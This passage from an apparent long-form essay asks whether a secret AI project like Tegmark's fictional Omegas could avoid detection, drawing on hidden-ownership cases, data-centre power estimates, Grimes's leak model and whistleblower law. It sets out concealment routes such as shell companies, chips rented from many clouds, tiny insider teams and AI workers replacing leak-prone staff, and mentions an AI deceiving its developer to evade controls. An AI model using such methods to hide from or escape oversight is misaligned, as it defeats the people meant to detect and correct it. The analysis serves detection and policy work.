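A secret AI project could copy only part of Hwang's strategy. A swap gives its holder the profit on a share but normally not the vote, so it can make a hidden owner rich without giving him control of a newspaper or a chip maker. Hwang's banks also had good reason to ask what else he owned. A project trading with its own money would face fewer questions but grow more slowly.

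### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based in Zug, Switzerland, was a real front company. It made and sold governments cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company from its founder, Boris Hagelin, for 25 million Swiss francs. The agencies had it sell many of its customers machines whose ciphers they could break.

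Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how the CIA and the BND hid their purchase of Crypto AG. A law firm in Liechtenstein, the apparent owner, believed it was acting for a German trust company, which believed it was acting for the German government's property office. The property office passed the shares to the BND, which gave half of them to the CIA without telling the trust company. The shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so no register had to name the owner. If anyone asked too many questions, the electronics company Siemens was ready to pretend it was the owner.

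Crypto AG was never large. Its new building housed 180 employees in 1966, and the CIA and the BND each paid about $3.5 million for half of the company. It mattered because its customers included well over 100 countries, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. The BND left at the end of 1993, and the CIA carried on alone. The secret officially lasted almost 50 years, until February 2020.

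Crypto AG's secret ownership had nearly come out several times. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, describes how the company's former head of research went to the federal police in 1977. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. He was right, but the police needed a suspect machine to test, and army specialists couldn't get one until 1982. They found a discrepancy between its circuits and its manual, which neither proved nor disproved his story.

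In the early 1990s Iran held Hans Bühler, a salesman for Crypto AG, for nine months on suspicion of spying. After his release the company dismissed him, and journalists took up the case. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any tampering. The police closed their inquiry in 1995 without finding out who owned Crypto AG. Its ownership had been traced only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money.

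Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG. It told the police it had no sign of this, because it wanted to read the weak ciphers too. No private project could count on that kind of help, so Crypto AG's 50 years of secrecy are a poor guide to how long the Omegas could have stayed hidden. They would be a better guide if a government ran the project or chose to protect it.

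Journalists at the *Washington Post* and at German and Swiss television exposed Crypto AG's owners in 2020, two years after the company split up. They worked from the owners' own secret history of the operation, which American intelligence officials had written some time after 2000. The Germans obtained a copy in about 2005, and that copy later reached the journalists.

### What gave them away

| Hidden owner | Size | Time before exposure | What exposed it |
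|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | 27,440 acres for about $5 million | 18 months | A reporter's interview |
| Flannery Associates | 52,000 acres for over $800 million | About 5 years | Its own lawsuit, then a newspaper report |
| Archegos | Over $160 billion in bets on $36 billion of capital | About 1 year | Losses it couldn't cover |
| Crypto AG | Customers in over 100 countries | Almost 50 years | A leaked internal history |

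Company registers didn't identify any of the hidden parties. Other records helped outsiders notice unusual activity. Local newspapers in Florida and California could see land changing hands, and the bank employee could see a strange list of shareholders. But these records led only to the name of a company or a bank. Journalists identified the hidden party in three of the four cases, with the help of an evasive answer, an account of a private pitch and a leaked document.

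In Solano County, California, unusual prices for farms made people curious but didn't show who was buying. ViacomCBS stock rose about 150 percent in less than three months without any public news to justify it, and most investors still had no idea that one man was behind the rise. The Omegas' rivals, who notice that their trading strategies have stopped working, would likewise know that somebody was beating them, but not necessarily who.

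Investigators might also suspect the wrong owner. People near Orlando suspected aircraft makers because those companies built large secretive sites, and officials in California suspected China because a Chinese company had recently tried something similar. An unexplained fortune in 2026 would probably make investigators suspect sanctions evasion, drug money or a foreign government before a hidden AI, though a hidden AI seems much less strange now than when Tegmark wrote his story.

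Four famous cases are too few to show how often each kind of exposure happens. They also overrepresent exposure by journalists, because a scheme that a tax inspector quietly stops seldom becomes famous. The rules have also changed since 1970, at least in Europe, so a company there would now find it harder to hide its owner the way Crypto AG did.

### The owners nobody found

The largest gap in this evidence is that it leaves out owners who were never exposed. Suppose ten people secretly buy companies in the same year, and reporters expose five of them after two years and never expose the other five. Anyone who studies only the known cases will conclude that such secrets last two years, even though half of them last indefinitely.

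Crypto AG was nearly one of the missing cases. If American officials hadn't written their history, or if the German copy had stayed in a safe, the longest secret in the table would be Flannery's five years instead of Crypto AG's fifty. Even after the leak, the Swiss committee considered it lucky that the intelligence service's important files on the company had survived in a converted wartime bunker. The service and its predecessors had destroyed many other records, some as late as 2014 and against the rules.

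The famous cases are also biased in the other direction, toward owners that grew unusually large, because newspapers don't investigate a hidden buyer whom a bank stops in the first week. The undiscovered owners are more likely to resemble Crypto AG than Archegos. A company with a modest staff and steady customers gives outsiders little reason to look, while someone who bought half of a large broadcaster every few months would have trouble staying unnoticed, even with the shares under another name.

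The Omegas differ from all four most in their speed. Disney spent about $9,000 a day on land and Flannery about $400,000, less than half of what the Omegas earned on MTurk by their first Sunday. Only Archegos grew at anything like their pace. Its capital doubled about every 11 weeks, while the Omegas' film revenue doubled every 18 days. The Omegas could also spend that revenue, whereas most of Hwang's fortune disappeared when he stopped buying.

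The Omegas also enter one industry after another, whereas Disney and Flannery each bought land in one area, Archegos concentrated on a few shares, and Crypto AG sold one kind of product. Disney could stop once it had enough land for a park, but the Omegas have to keep buying and selling for years, and each new market adds sellers, competitors, bankers and reporters who might notice them.

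## Would computers, electricity and fast growth give the project away?

People near Orlando could tell that somebody was buying up land months before they learned it was Disney. Outsiders might likewise notice that a secret AI project has built something large, but not learn who is behind it or what it is for. The project would be harder to hide than Disney's purchases were, because its computers need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity, and its companies grow fast enough to alarm competitors.

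### From chips to megawatts

Analysts usually give a data centre's size as its IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw, not counting the cooling. If they know how many chips it has, they multiply that number by the power each chip's server draws, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains. A recent Nvidia server rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 AI chips and draws about 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. For 100,000 chips, that gives

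100,000 × 1.9 kW = 190,000 kW = 190 MW.

Epoch AI assumes cooling and electrical losses add about 20 percent to peak demand at data centres run by giants such as Google and Amazon, and 40 percent elsewhere. An unknown company's site might therefore need 266 MW. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), 300 MW is enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day, so the site would add about a city's worth of demand to the local grid.

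Chinese chips give a similar result. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts a Huawei data centre at 170 megawatts with about 112,400 of the company's Ascend chips, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Chips, at 1.9 kW each | IT power | With cooling | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 MW | 5 MW | The number Sable steals |
| 53,000 | 100 MW | 140 MW | About where Epoch AI's tracking starts |
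| 100,000 | 190 MW | 266 MW | The example above |
| 200,000 | 380 MW | 532 MW | The number in Sable's overnight test |
| 500,000 | 950 MW | 1,330 MW | About the size of Colossus 2 |

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 946 MW of IT power. It was the largest in the world in September 2026, but by November New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. A project with 100,000 chips would need a fifth as much power as Colossus 2, but far more than an ordinary office or factory uses.

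Smaller data centres are harder to find, according to Epoch AI, which mainly tracks those of about 100 MW or more. A site just below that size could hold about 53,000 recent chips, each roughly as powerful as 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s. Together, they could do 10^26 operations in about three weeks, enough to bring a developer under California's AI law.

But the leading companies would soon have far more computing capacity than such a site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, compared with 100,000 at the leading sites in mid-2024. The hidden site would have about 130,000, more than the leading sites had in mid-2024 but less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A project that stayed small would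 need much better software than its rivals, as the Omegas have.

The Omegas' solar power would make their data centres easier to see. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their full power on average, so a site that needs 266 MW day and night would need more than 1,000 MW of panels, plus batteries. At five to seven acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 8 to 12 square miles.

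### What satellites, permits and sales reveal

Epoch AI learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It then studies satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and sometimes drone or thermal images. When it doesn't know the number of chips, it can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside. About 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so it would probably put the 190 MW site between 135 and 265 MW.

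Analysts can use satellite pictures to study even a remote site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the Huawei site, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But a secret project wouldn't announce anything, so somebody would first have to notice the construction and wonder what it was. The pictures also can't show who is using the machines. SpaceX's AI business owns Colossus 1, an older site, but its competitor Anthropic uses it, and the building would look the same from above with any other tenant.

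The local electricity company would know more. The Texas Tribune reported in August 2026 that ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, has information on how much power a project could use, where it is and who is building it. ERCOT treats this as private and publishes only totals.

A site with its own power plant avoids the grid but may need an environmental permit. Mason McCallister, an estate agent in Bells, Texas, noticed survey markers near his home and spent months finding out why they were there. He searched property records, while his family questioned the surveyors and asked a neighbour whether he had sold his land. McCallister found a power-plant permit for a company with the same address as Black Mountain, a Fort Worth energy and data-centre developer. He then drove 100 miles to a public meeting, where Black Mountain's chief executive confirmed that the company was exploring a data centre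 in the Bells area.

Not every project leaves this many records. Méndez, Goldenstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Where to find information about data centers in Texas* that the information available depends on whether a project seeks tax breaks, whether it needs rezoning or special permits, and how it will get power and water. A well-funded project might not seek a tax break, but it would still need power.

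Buying the chips would also attract attention. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site cost $6.4 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, 190 MW would cost about $7 billion, which is nearly 20 years of the Omegas' income from MTurk but only ten weeks of their film revenue at its third-month level. The chip maker's sales staff would certainly notice an unknown customer who wanted to spend billions. The public might not, because US-listed companies must disclose that a customer accounts for 10 percent or more of their revenue but don't have to name it.

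#### Renting from several companies

Renting chips avoids most of these records. If a project rented 10,000 chips from each of ten cloud companies, it would need no new building or grid connection, and each supplier would see only a tenth of the total. At $2 an hour per H100, the Omegas could rent about 20,800 chips around the clock with their $1 million a day.

Each of the ten suppliers would have a customer spending $480,000 a day, so someone at the supplier would probably ask what the customer did. A front company could answer convincingly if it ran a popular streaming service, but not if it was a shell company with only a postal address.

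Chips in ten places can easily run separate copies of a finished AI. Training one large model across them is much harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and connections between cities are slower than cables inside a building. The Omegas would also have to put Prometheus on machines that strangers manage, even though they had worked hard to keep it off the internet.

### Chips bought through a front company

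American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so some buyers hide who they are. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with buying Nvidia chips through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor and sending them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors said that, despite its name, the company had never taken part in a property deal.

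The prosecutors alleged that 400 A100 chips reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and one of 50 separate H200s. The prosecutors described almost $3.9 million in bank transfers from China and accused the defendants of inventing contracts and falsifying paperwork. They traced the alleged scheme through payments and documents, without needing satellite images. Installed in servers, 400 A100s use about 0.3 MW, roughly as much power as a large supermarket.

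Much larger numbers may have got through. The Center for a New American Security, a research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is higher than the 100,000 in the example above, but many smugglers were supplying many buyers, so no single buyer had to hide all the chips.

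A secret project in the United States wouldn't need to smuggle chips, because it could buy them legally for a front company that claims to run a commercial cloud service. The staff of the Omegas' data centres believe they are running such a service.

### Data centres with hidden owners

Large companies already hide their identities when they build data centres. The Texas Tribune reported that Meta negotiated tax breaks worth millions of dollars for two data centres through shell companies, Winner, LLC in Fort Worth and Wurldwide, LLC in El Paso. Fort Worth approved its deal before the public knew that Meta was involved.

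Developers also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar them from revealing what they learn. Michigan Public reported that researchers in Virginia found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 data centre projects they surveyed. In Louisiana, reporters found that elected officials had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, for data centres and other projects. The NDAs for one data centre used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel".

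The developers have ordinary business reasons for using NDAs. Wes Cummins, the head of the company behind the Louisiana site, said its plans could affect its share price, so an NDA kept officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. He admitted that NDAs feel "sneaky to people". Other companies don't want competitors to know where they are building, or fear that residents will organise against them. But NDAs aren't essential. Elsewhere in Louisiana, West Feliciana Parish arranged a $10 billion data centre without any and posted the contracts on its website.

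#### Balloonist LLC

The development corporation in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, signed an NDA in December 2023 with an unknown company called Balloonist LLC. According to Wisconsin Watch, the agreement barred the corporation from revealing even that a project existed. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for an agreement with another shell company, Degas LLC. Neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data centre.

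Officials first announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA. A news report identified Meta as the likely owner in April, and Meta confirmed it in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Pledges $1 Billion to Build AI Data Center in Wisconsin* (2025). A project costing more than $1 billion therefore stayed out of public view for over a year, and its owner was not officially named for almost two.

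Balloonist did less well in Menomonie, in the northwest of the state. The city signed an NDA with it in February 2024 and two months later changed its land-use rules so that "warehousing" included data centres. In July 2025 the city's press release *Proposed Data Center* named Balloonist as the developer but not the company behind it. FOX6's *Mystery company's $1.6B data center proposed for Wisconsin farmland draws residents' ire* reported a complaint that nobody had told even the city council which company that was.

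After residents objected, the city paused the project in September 2025 and then changed its zoning rules, so Balloonist has to apply again. The council delayed another vote on the rules in October 2026, according to Baxtel's *Balloonist*. The hidden owner had a year and a half to prepare, but it still needed permission to build from people who now distrusted it.

#### How reporters identified Meta

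Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* describes Balloonist as a confirmed Meta subsidiary and shows how to trace companies like it. A developer called J5 LLC wanted to build on about 600 acres in Piqua, Ohio, where officials had signed an NDA that kept J5's owner secret. But a Nevada filing by J5 gave its address as 1601 Willow Road, a building at Meta's headquarters, and listed a former senior Facebook lawyer as its manager.

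The reporter then looked at Pamela Gregorski, who had signed some of J5's documents and worked for a company that handles corporate paperwork. A database of companies listed her as an officer of 78 of them. Six had links to data centres, and four of those were already known to belong to Meta. She had also set up DB Stu LLC, the developer of another proposed site in Ohio, on the same day as Balloonist.

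The owner of one of the six, Hatchbo LLC, remained unknown, although anyone could see that the company was planning an enormous data centre. Hatchbo had agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment, more than half of Colossus 2's IT power, for ten years. The supplier's filing described Hatchbo's parent only as a large technology company, and Hunterbrook couldn't confirm that it was Meta.

Meta needed secrecy only until it had its land and permits, so it had little reason to remove every clue. A secret AI project would presumably not register a shell company at its own headquarters. But it would need hundreds of companies, and anyone who found one mistake could use the same method to find the others. Residents who can't identify a developer usually suspect a well-known technology company, which would give a hidden project some cover while it builds. But it would eventually have to explain itself,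 because a large data centre that opens without known customers is much stranger than one that hasn't opened yet.

### Laws against the secrecy

Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new American bills on data centres within a year, with limits on NDAs among the new themes. By the end of July 2026, the current legislatures had passed 47 bills and resolutions on data centres, but few of them end the secrecy. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, found that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had proposed restricting NDAs, but that by 21 August only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure.

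The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would ban state and local authorities from signing NDAs that hide data centres of 100 MW or more, so the smaller site in the example above might narrowly escape it. New Jersey's Senate approved a stricter bill in October, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). The bill would also cover agreements with land sellers and deny planning approval to developers who break the rules. Pennsylvania's governor has banned NDAs on data centres at the agencies he oversees. By contrast, a Florida measure lets cities and counties sign NDAs with technology companies for up to 12 months, WUSF (2026) reported.

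A ban on NDAs lets officials tell the public what they know, but it doesn't help if they don't know who owns the company. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott went further and asked regulators to refuse grid connections to data centres that don't disclose who owns them and how much power and water they use. A company could still name a nominee as its owner.

Texas also had trouble getting answers to simpler questions. The law requires data centres to report their water use, but fewer than a fifth of the 341 that the state surveyed in 2025 replied, so a secret project would not have stood out by ignoring the survey.

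### How fast is too fast?

A project with very good software might avoid building huge data centres, but its companies would still have to grow. The Omegas' film revenue doubles every 18 days and reaches $100 million a day after three months.

World output is about $120 trillion a year, or $330 billion a day, which is 3,300 times the Omegas' daily revenue of $100 million. If that revenue kept doubling every 18 days, it would equal world output after another 11.7 doublings, or about 210 days. That would be ten months after their streaming site opened.

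| Daily revenue | Comparison | Time after opening |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The film company in the story | 3 months |
| $290 million | OpenAI and Anthropic together, August 2026 | 4 months |
| $2 billion | Walmart or Amazon | 5½ months |
| $3.3 billion | 1 percent of world output | 6 months |
| $33 billion | 10 percent of world output | 8 months |
| $330 billion | World output | 10 months |

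This couldn't happen, since people can't spend their entire income on cartoons, and Tegmark doesn't suggest that they do. Revenue also isn't the same as output. If a baker buys flour for 50p and sells a loaf for £2, she adds only £1.50 to the economy. But the table shows how little time the Omegas have before their growth must either slow or become impossible to miss. At the record pace of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined revenue has doubled about every four and a half months, the same 11.7 doublings would take more than four years.

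#### Who would notice first?

Rivals would probably notice within days or weeks, when they started losing customers. The maker of an ordinary battery could buy the Omegas' one-minute battery in a shop and take it apart the same day. Its engineers might not understand how the battery worked, but they would know that a company with no famous scientists had overtaken the industry. They would want to find out how and hire the people responsible.

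Investors would notice soon after. Some hedge funds buy anonymised card payment records to see how companies are doing before official results come out. A streaming service selling 200 million episodes a day would stand out in these records even if it never published accounts. Investors in Netflix would also want to know where its customers had gone.

Government statisticians would take longer, and they usually can't name a company. In July 2016, Ireland's statistics office announced that the country's economy had grown by 26 percent in 2015, mostly because multinational companies had moved valuable assets there on paper. The office combined some of its figures so that nobody could identify individual companies. The jump was obvious, but outside economists didn't trace most of it to Apple until 2018.

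Patent offices would be slowest of all. They normally publish an application 18 months after the inventor first files it, by which time revenue that doubled every 18 days would have doubled 30 times. The applications could still be awkward for the Omegas later, because American and British law requires a human inventor. The Omegas would have to name people who hadn't invented anything, and a competitor who challenged a patent in court could question those people under oath.

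### Wouldn't it look like a general boom?

The Omegas' companies are in different countries and industries, and most people would have no reason to connect a Finnish solar panel with a South Korean battery. They might conclude that technology was advancing quickly.

This is more convincing in 2026 than it was in 2017, because a secret project could now hide in a real boom in data centre construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified more than 350 data centre campuses of over 100 MW that had been publicly announced since early 2021. A secret project with ten such campuses would own fewer than 3 percent of them. In Texas alone, ERCOT was receiving dozens of new requests for grid connections every quarter, many from speculators as well as established companies, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

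A front company could also explain its success easily now. Tegmark's Omegas had to invent film studios in Siberia because nobody would have believed that software made the films. A company today could say that it used AI and let everyone assume it meant a product from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Competitors could check that explanation, though. If a rival film studio bought the same public AI and still needed six months and a hundred people to make a series, it would know the front company had something better. The studio might suspect a secret deal with one of the AI companies and ask those companies about it. The boom hides the project well from neighbours and statisticians, but less well from people who use public AI every day and know what it can't do.

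The project also becomes harder to hide as it grows. To earn 1 percent of world output, or $1.2 trillion a year, without any company taking in more than $1 billion, it would need 1,200 companies. About that many private start-ups worldwide were valued at more than $1 billion in 2025, and most of them had much less than $1 billion in revenue. If the project used fewer companies, each would be famous, and journalists would profile its founder.

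Most new companies fail and the Omegas' hardly ever do, but an outsider can't notice this without already knowing which companies are theirs. A list of the year's most successful companies wouldn't help, because it contains only successes, whoever owns them. Shared lawyers, addresses and incorporation dates could reveal which companies belong together, as they did for Meta's shell companies in Ohio, though in a boom there are many more companies to check.

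## How many people would have to know, and would they keep quiet?

If one insider talked, reporters might not need to trace hundreds of companies through shared lawyers and addresses. But a secret AI project might have very few insiders, no matter how many people work for it.

The screenwriters and data-centre technicians in Tegmark's story have never heard of Prometheus, so they aren't insiders. Suppose a project owns 40 companies with 10,000 staff. A few dozen insiders could run the AI, decide which of its plans to follow, and pass its designs to laboratories with a false account of where they came from. Several hundred lawyers, accountants and nominees might know that the companies have a single owner, but not that the owner has an AI. If one of them talked, the public would learn about the ownership but could only guess at the reason for it.

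Secret services divide up work in the same way. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) notes that Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, described how planners split up operations so that any one leak would reveal little.

People who don't know there is a secret may reveal it by accident, because they don't know what to keep quiet about. A technician might mention at a party that her machines run at full capacity all night, although she has never heard of a customer. The few insiders also have to check the AI's work themselves, because nobody else knows it exists.

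### Grimes's model

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. His model includes only leaks from inside the group, deliberate or accidental, and assumes that one leak is enough to end the secret. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

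L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one talks, and the rest of the formula extends this from one year to t years.

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards:

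| Exposed secret | People counted | Years | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For 10,000 insiders at the lowest rate, the chance that someone talks in a given year is about 4 percent, and the chance of exposure within five years is 18 percent. The next table gives the five-year chance for groups of different sizes, at the lowest and highest rates:

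| People who know | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

A team of 50 would probably keep its secret for five years even at the highest leak rate. The 500 lawyers, accountants and nominees who know about the common owner are a bigger risk. To keep the chance of exposure below 5 percent over five years, a project could have about 2,500 insiders at the lowest rate but only 42 at the highest. Grimes used the lowest rate in his calculations to give the conspirators every advantage.

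One graph in his first version wrongly showed the chance of exposure falling as the conspirators died, though a secret that has come out can't become secret again. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed the equations for groups whose size changes. The mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which assume a group of constant size. Some readers wanted more than a correction. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one called the numbers that Grimes had put into the model "completely unsupportable", and Richard Tol, an economist, pointed out that statisticians had been able to handle changing probabilities since 1972.

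The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. The yearly figure can never exceed 1 however many people know, so 10,000 and 100,000 insiders both come out at 99 percent in the last column. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes kept his lowest leak rate but counted in weeks, and found that a plot involving 2.1 million telecoms workers would have an even chance of exposure after five weeks. The yearly formula gives 36 weeks. For a group of 50, the two versions give almost the same result.

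### Is the leak rate too high or too low?

The leak rate matters much more than the details of the formula, and it could be wrong in either direction. Hagen first objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. If ten programmes the size of PRISM each ran for six years and only one leaked, the rate would be one leak in 1.8 million person-years, about a seventh of Grimes's lowest rate.

But Grimes also counted every employee of the NSA as an insider, and most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the same leak implies a rate of leaks per person 100 times higher, and a team of 50 would have about a 10 percent chance of exposure in five years instead of 0.1 percent. Grimes acknowledged both problems. He thought the true rate was probably higher than his estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly.

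Hagen also discusses an objection from the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who pointed out that the people who exposed these secrets weren't conspirators. Peter Buxtun, for example, learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service and went to the press after his managers ignored him. Hagen replies that Buxtun still worked for the institution with the secret. In a front company, staff who start out unaware therefore matter too, because any of them might discover the secret and they never agreed to keep it.

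The model also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk. The Omegas' chief executive picked his team for idealism, which might make them unusually loyal as long as they believe in the plan. If he announced that he meant to rule the world himself, many of them might want to talk on the same day.

### Could AIs replace the people who might talk?

A company could keep the number of insiders low by giving most of the secret work to AIs. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical secret military project in North Korea. Workers can't leave the site for years. They take frequent lie-detector tests, their bosses read everything they write, and they suspect that the news they are given about the rest of the project is fake. The essay suggests that many autocracies would run projects this way if it were cheap and people could still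 work well under such conditions.

Secrecy might be easier to keep with AI workers. They can't leave the workplace, and their owner can record everything they read and write, question them at length and erase their memories. The author thought a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its other researchers to unrelated work, so that nobody noticed a wave of departures, and use AI to watch the remaining staff for leaks.

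At the highest leak rate in Grimes's model, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 reduces the chance of exposure within five years from 66 percent to 6 percent.

The author listed several objections. Employees might leak before the AIs replaced them, and the data centres would be visible from space. Secrecy would also make it harder to raise money and learn from customers. Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway. The author considered these objections reasonable but not decisive, and so judged the scenario somewhat unlikely but plausible. A reviewer of the essay was more sceptical, expecting companies to respect their employees' preferences and to be slow to reorganise around AI workers.

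The leading companies didn't look much like this in 2026. Most of Anthropic's employees could use its internal models, and Axios had more than two dozen sources for its article on the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. To start keeping secrets now, a company would have to take access away from thousands of people, and they would notice.

A commenter on the essay expected competition to prevent a secret intelligence explosion, or at least make it easier to deal with. The commenter argued that any sudden jump in ability would probably come from one of the largest companies, and that if only one or two were capable of it, governments would know which ones to police. The author replied that perhaps three companies might attempt it at once, and that outsiders could still be surprised. If a company releases a model every six months while its research accelerates, customers see a bigger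 jump with each release, even though the company's own staff see steady progress.

By the commenter's argument, governments that watched only the largest companies would miss a team like the Omegas. But if only the largest companies can make such a jump, a team outside them could not make it.

### Would anyone believe an insider?

The essay imagines an AI researcher announcing on social media that the intelligence explosion has begun. Most readers would probably dismiss this as hype, because people in the industry often exaggerate. The author thought readers might take a report of real harm caused by an AI more seriously. Someone might also work out that a company was running far more chips than its public products could need, but outsiders seldom have the figures to do this.

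People have ignored true warnings before. A group that included a Public Health Service employee wrote to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* about the Tuskegee study, and nothing happened. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported this and Congress got involved, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out without much effect. Hagen argues that Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he brought proof.

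Hagen uses these cases against Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. This objection weakens the model less than it seems to, because Grimes measured the time until a leak succeeded. His rate for PRISM leaves out Klein, Drake and Binney, so it is closer to a rate of successful leaks than of all leaks.

Another commenter on the essay thought a whistleblower would need logs of the AI doing research by itself, the results of that research, or a large collection of internal messages and papers. The author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers after the discussion. The commenter also worried that a company could spread false leaks about intelligence explosions until nobody believed a real one.

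An insider at a secret AI project could also publish something that anyone can check, such as a proof of a famous open problem. This would have been sensational in 2017, but in late 2026 people would believe the proof and might assume that a well-known company's model produced it. To expose the project, the insider would also need ownership papers or bank records that connect it to its companies. She wouldn't have to convince the public, though, because a tax inspector who has the names of two companies and a reason to think they share an owner can demand the remaining documents.

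### What protection would an insider have?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote about soft takeoff, left his research job at OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after the press reported this. A small team that expected to own much of the world economy could offer its members far more than $2 million to stay quiet, and no reporter would know that they had signed anything.

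The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. In the private sector, it mostly protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, so it usually doesn't cover someone who warns about a dangerous but legal AI. Most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law.

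California's SB 53 goes further. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of the act, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. It's unclear exactly who counts as responsible, and the protection applies only to people with California employment contracts. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

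According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects these employees when they go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention journalists, who exposed three of the four hidden owners described earlier. The largest developers must also set up channels for reporting concerns and train staff to use them, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026).

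One of the Omegas might have trouble using this law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the act's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes an AI deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An Omega who caught Prometheus doing that could report it. But one who only objected to secretly buying newspapers would have to show that the purchases posed a catastrophic risk or broke the act.

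The whistleblower protections in SB 53 wouldn't cover most people who work for the Omegas' front companies, because they apply to employees of companies that train advanced AI, and a streaming service that sells cartoons doesn't. A data-centre company might count if the project used it to train Prometheus, but its technicians would have to find out what their machines were doing before they could report it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, so the law wouldn't help freelance screenwriters or outside lawyers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

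Front-company staff are better protected if they report an ordinary offense. A bookkeeper who tells the authorities about payments to a studio that doesn't exist is reporting possible fraud, even if she has never heard of Prometheus. Federal law also offers people who report money laundering a share of the penalties in large cases.

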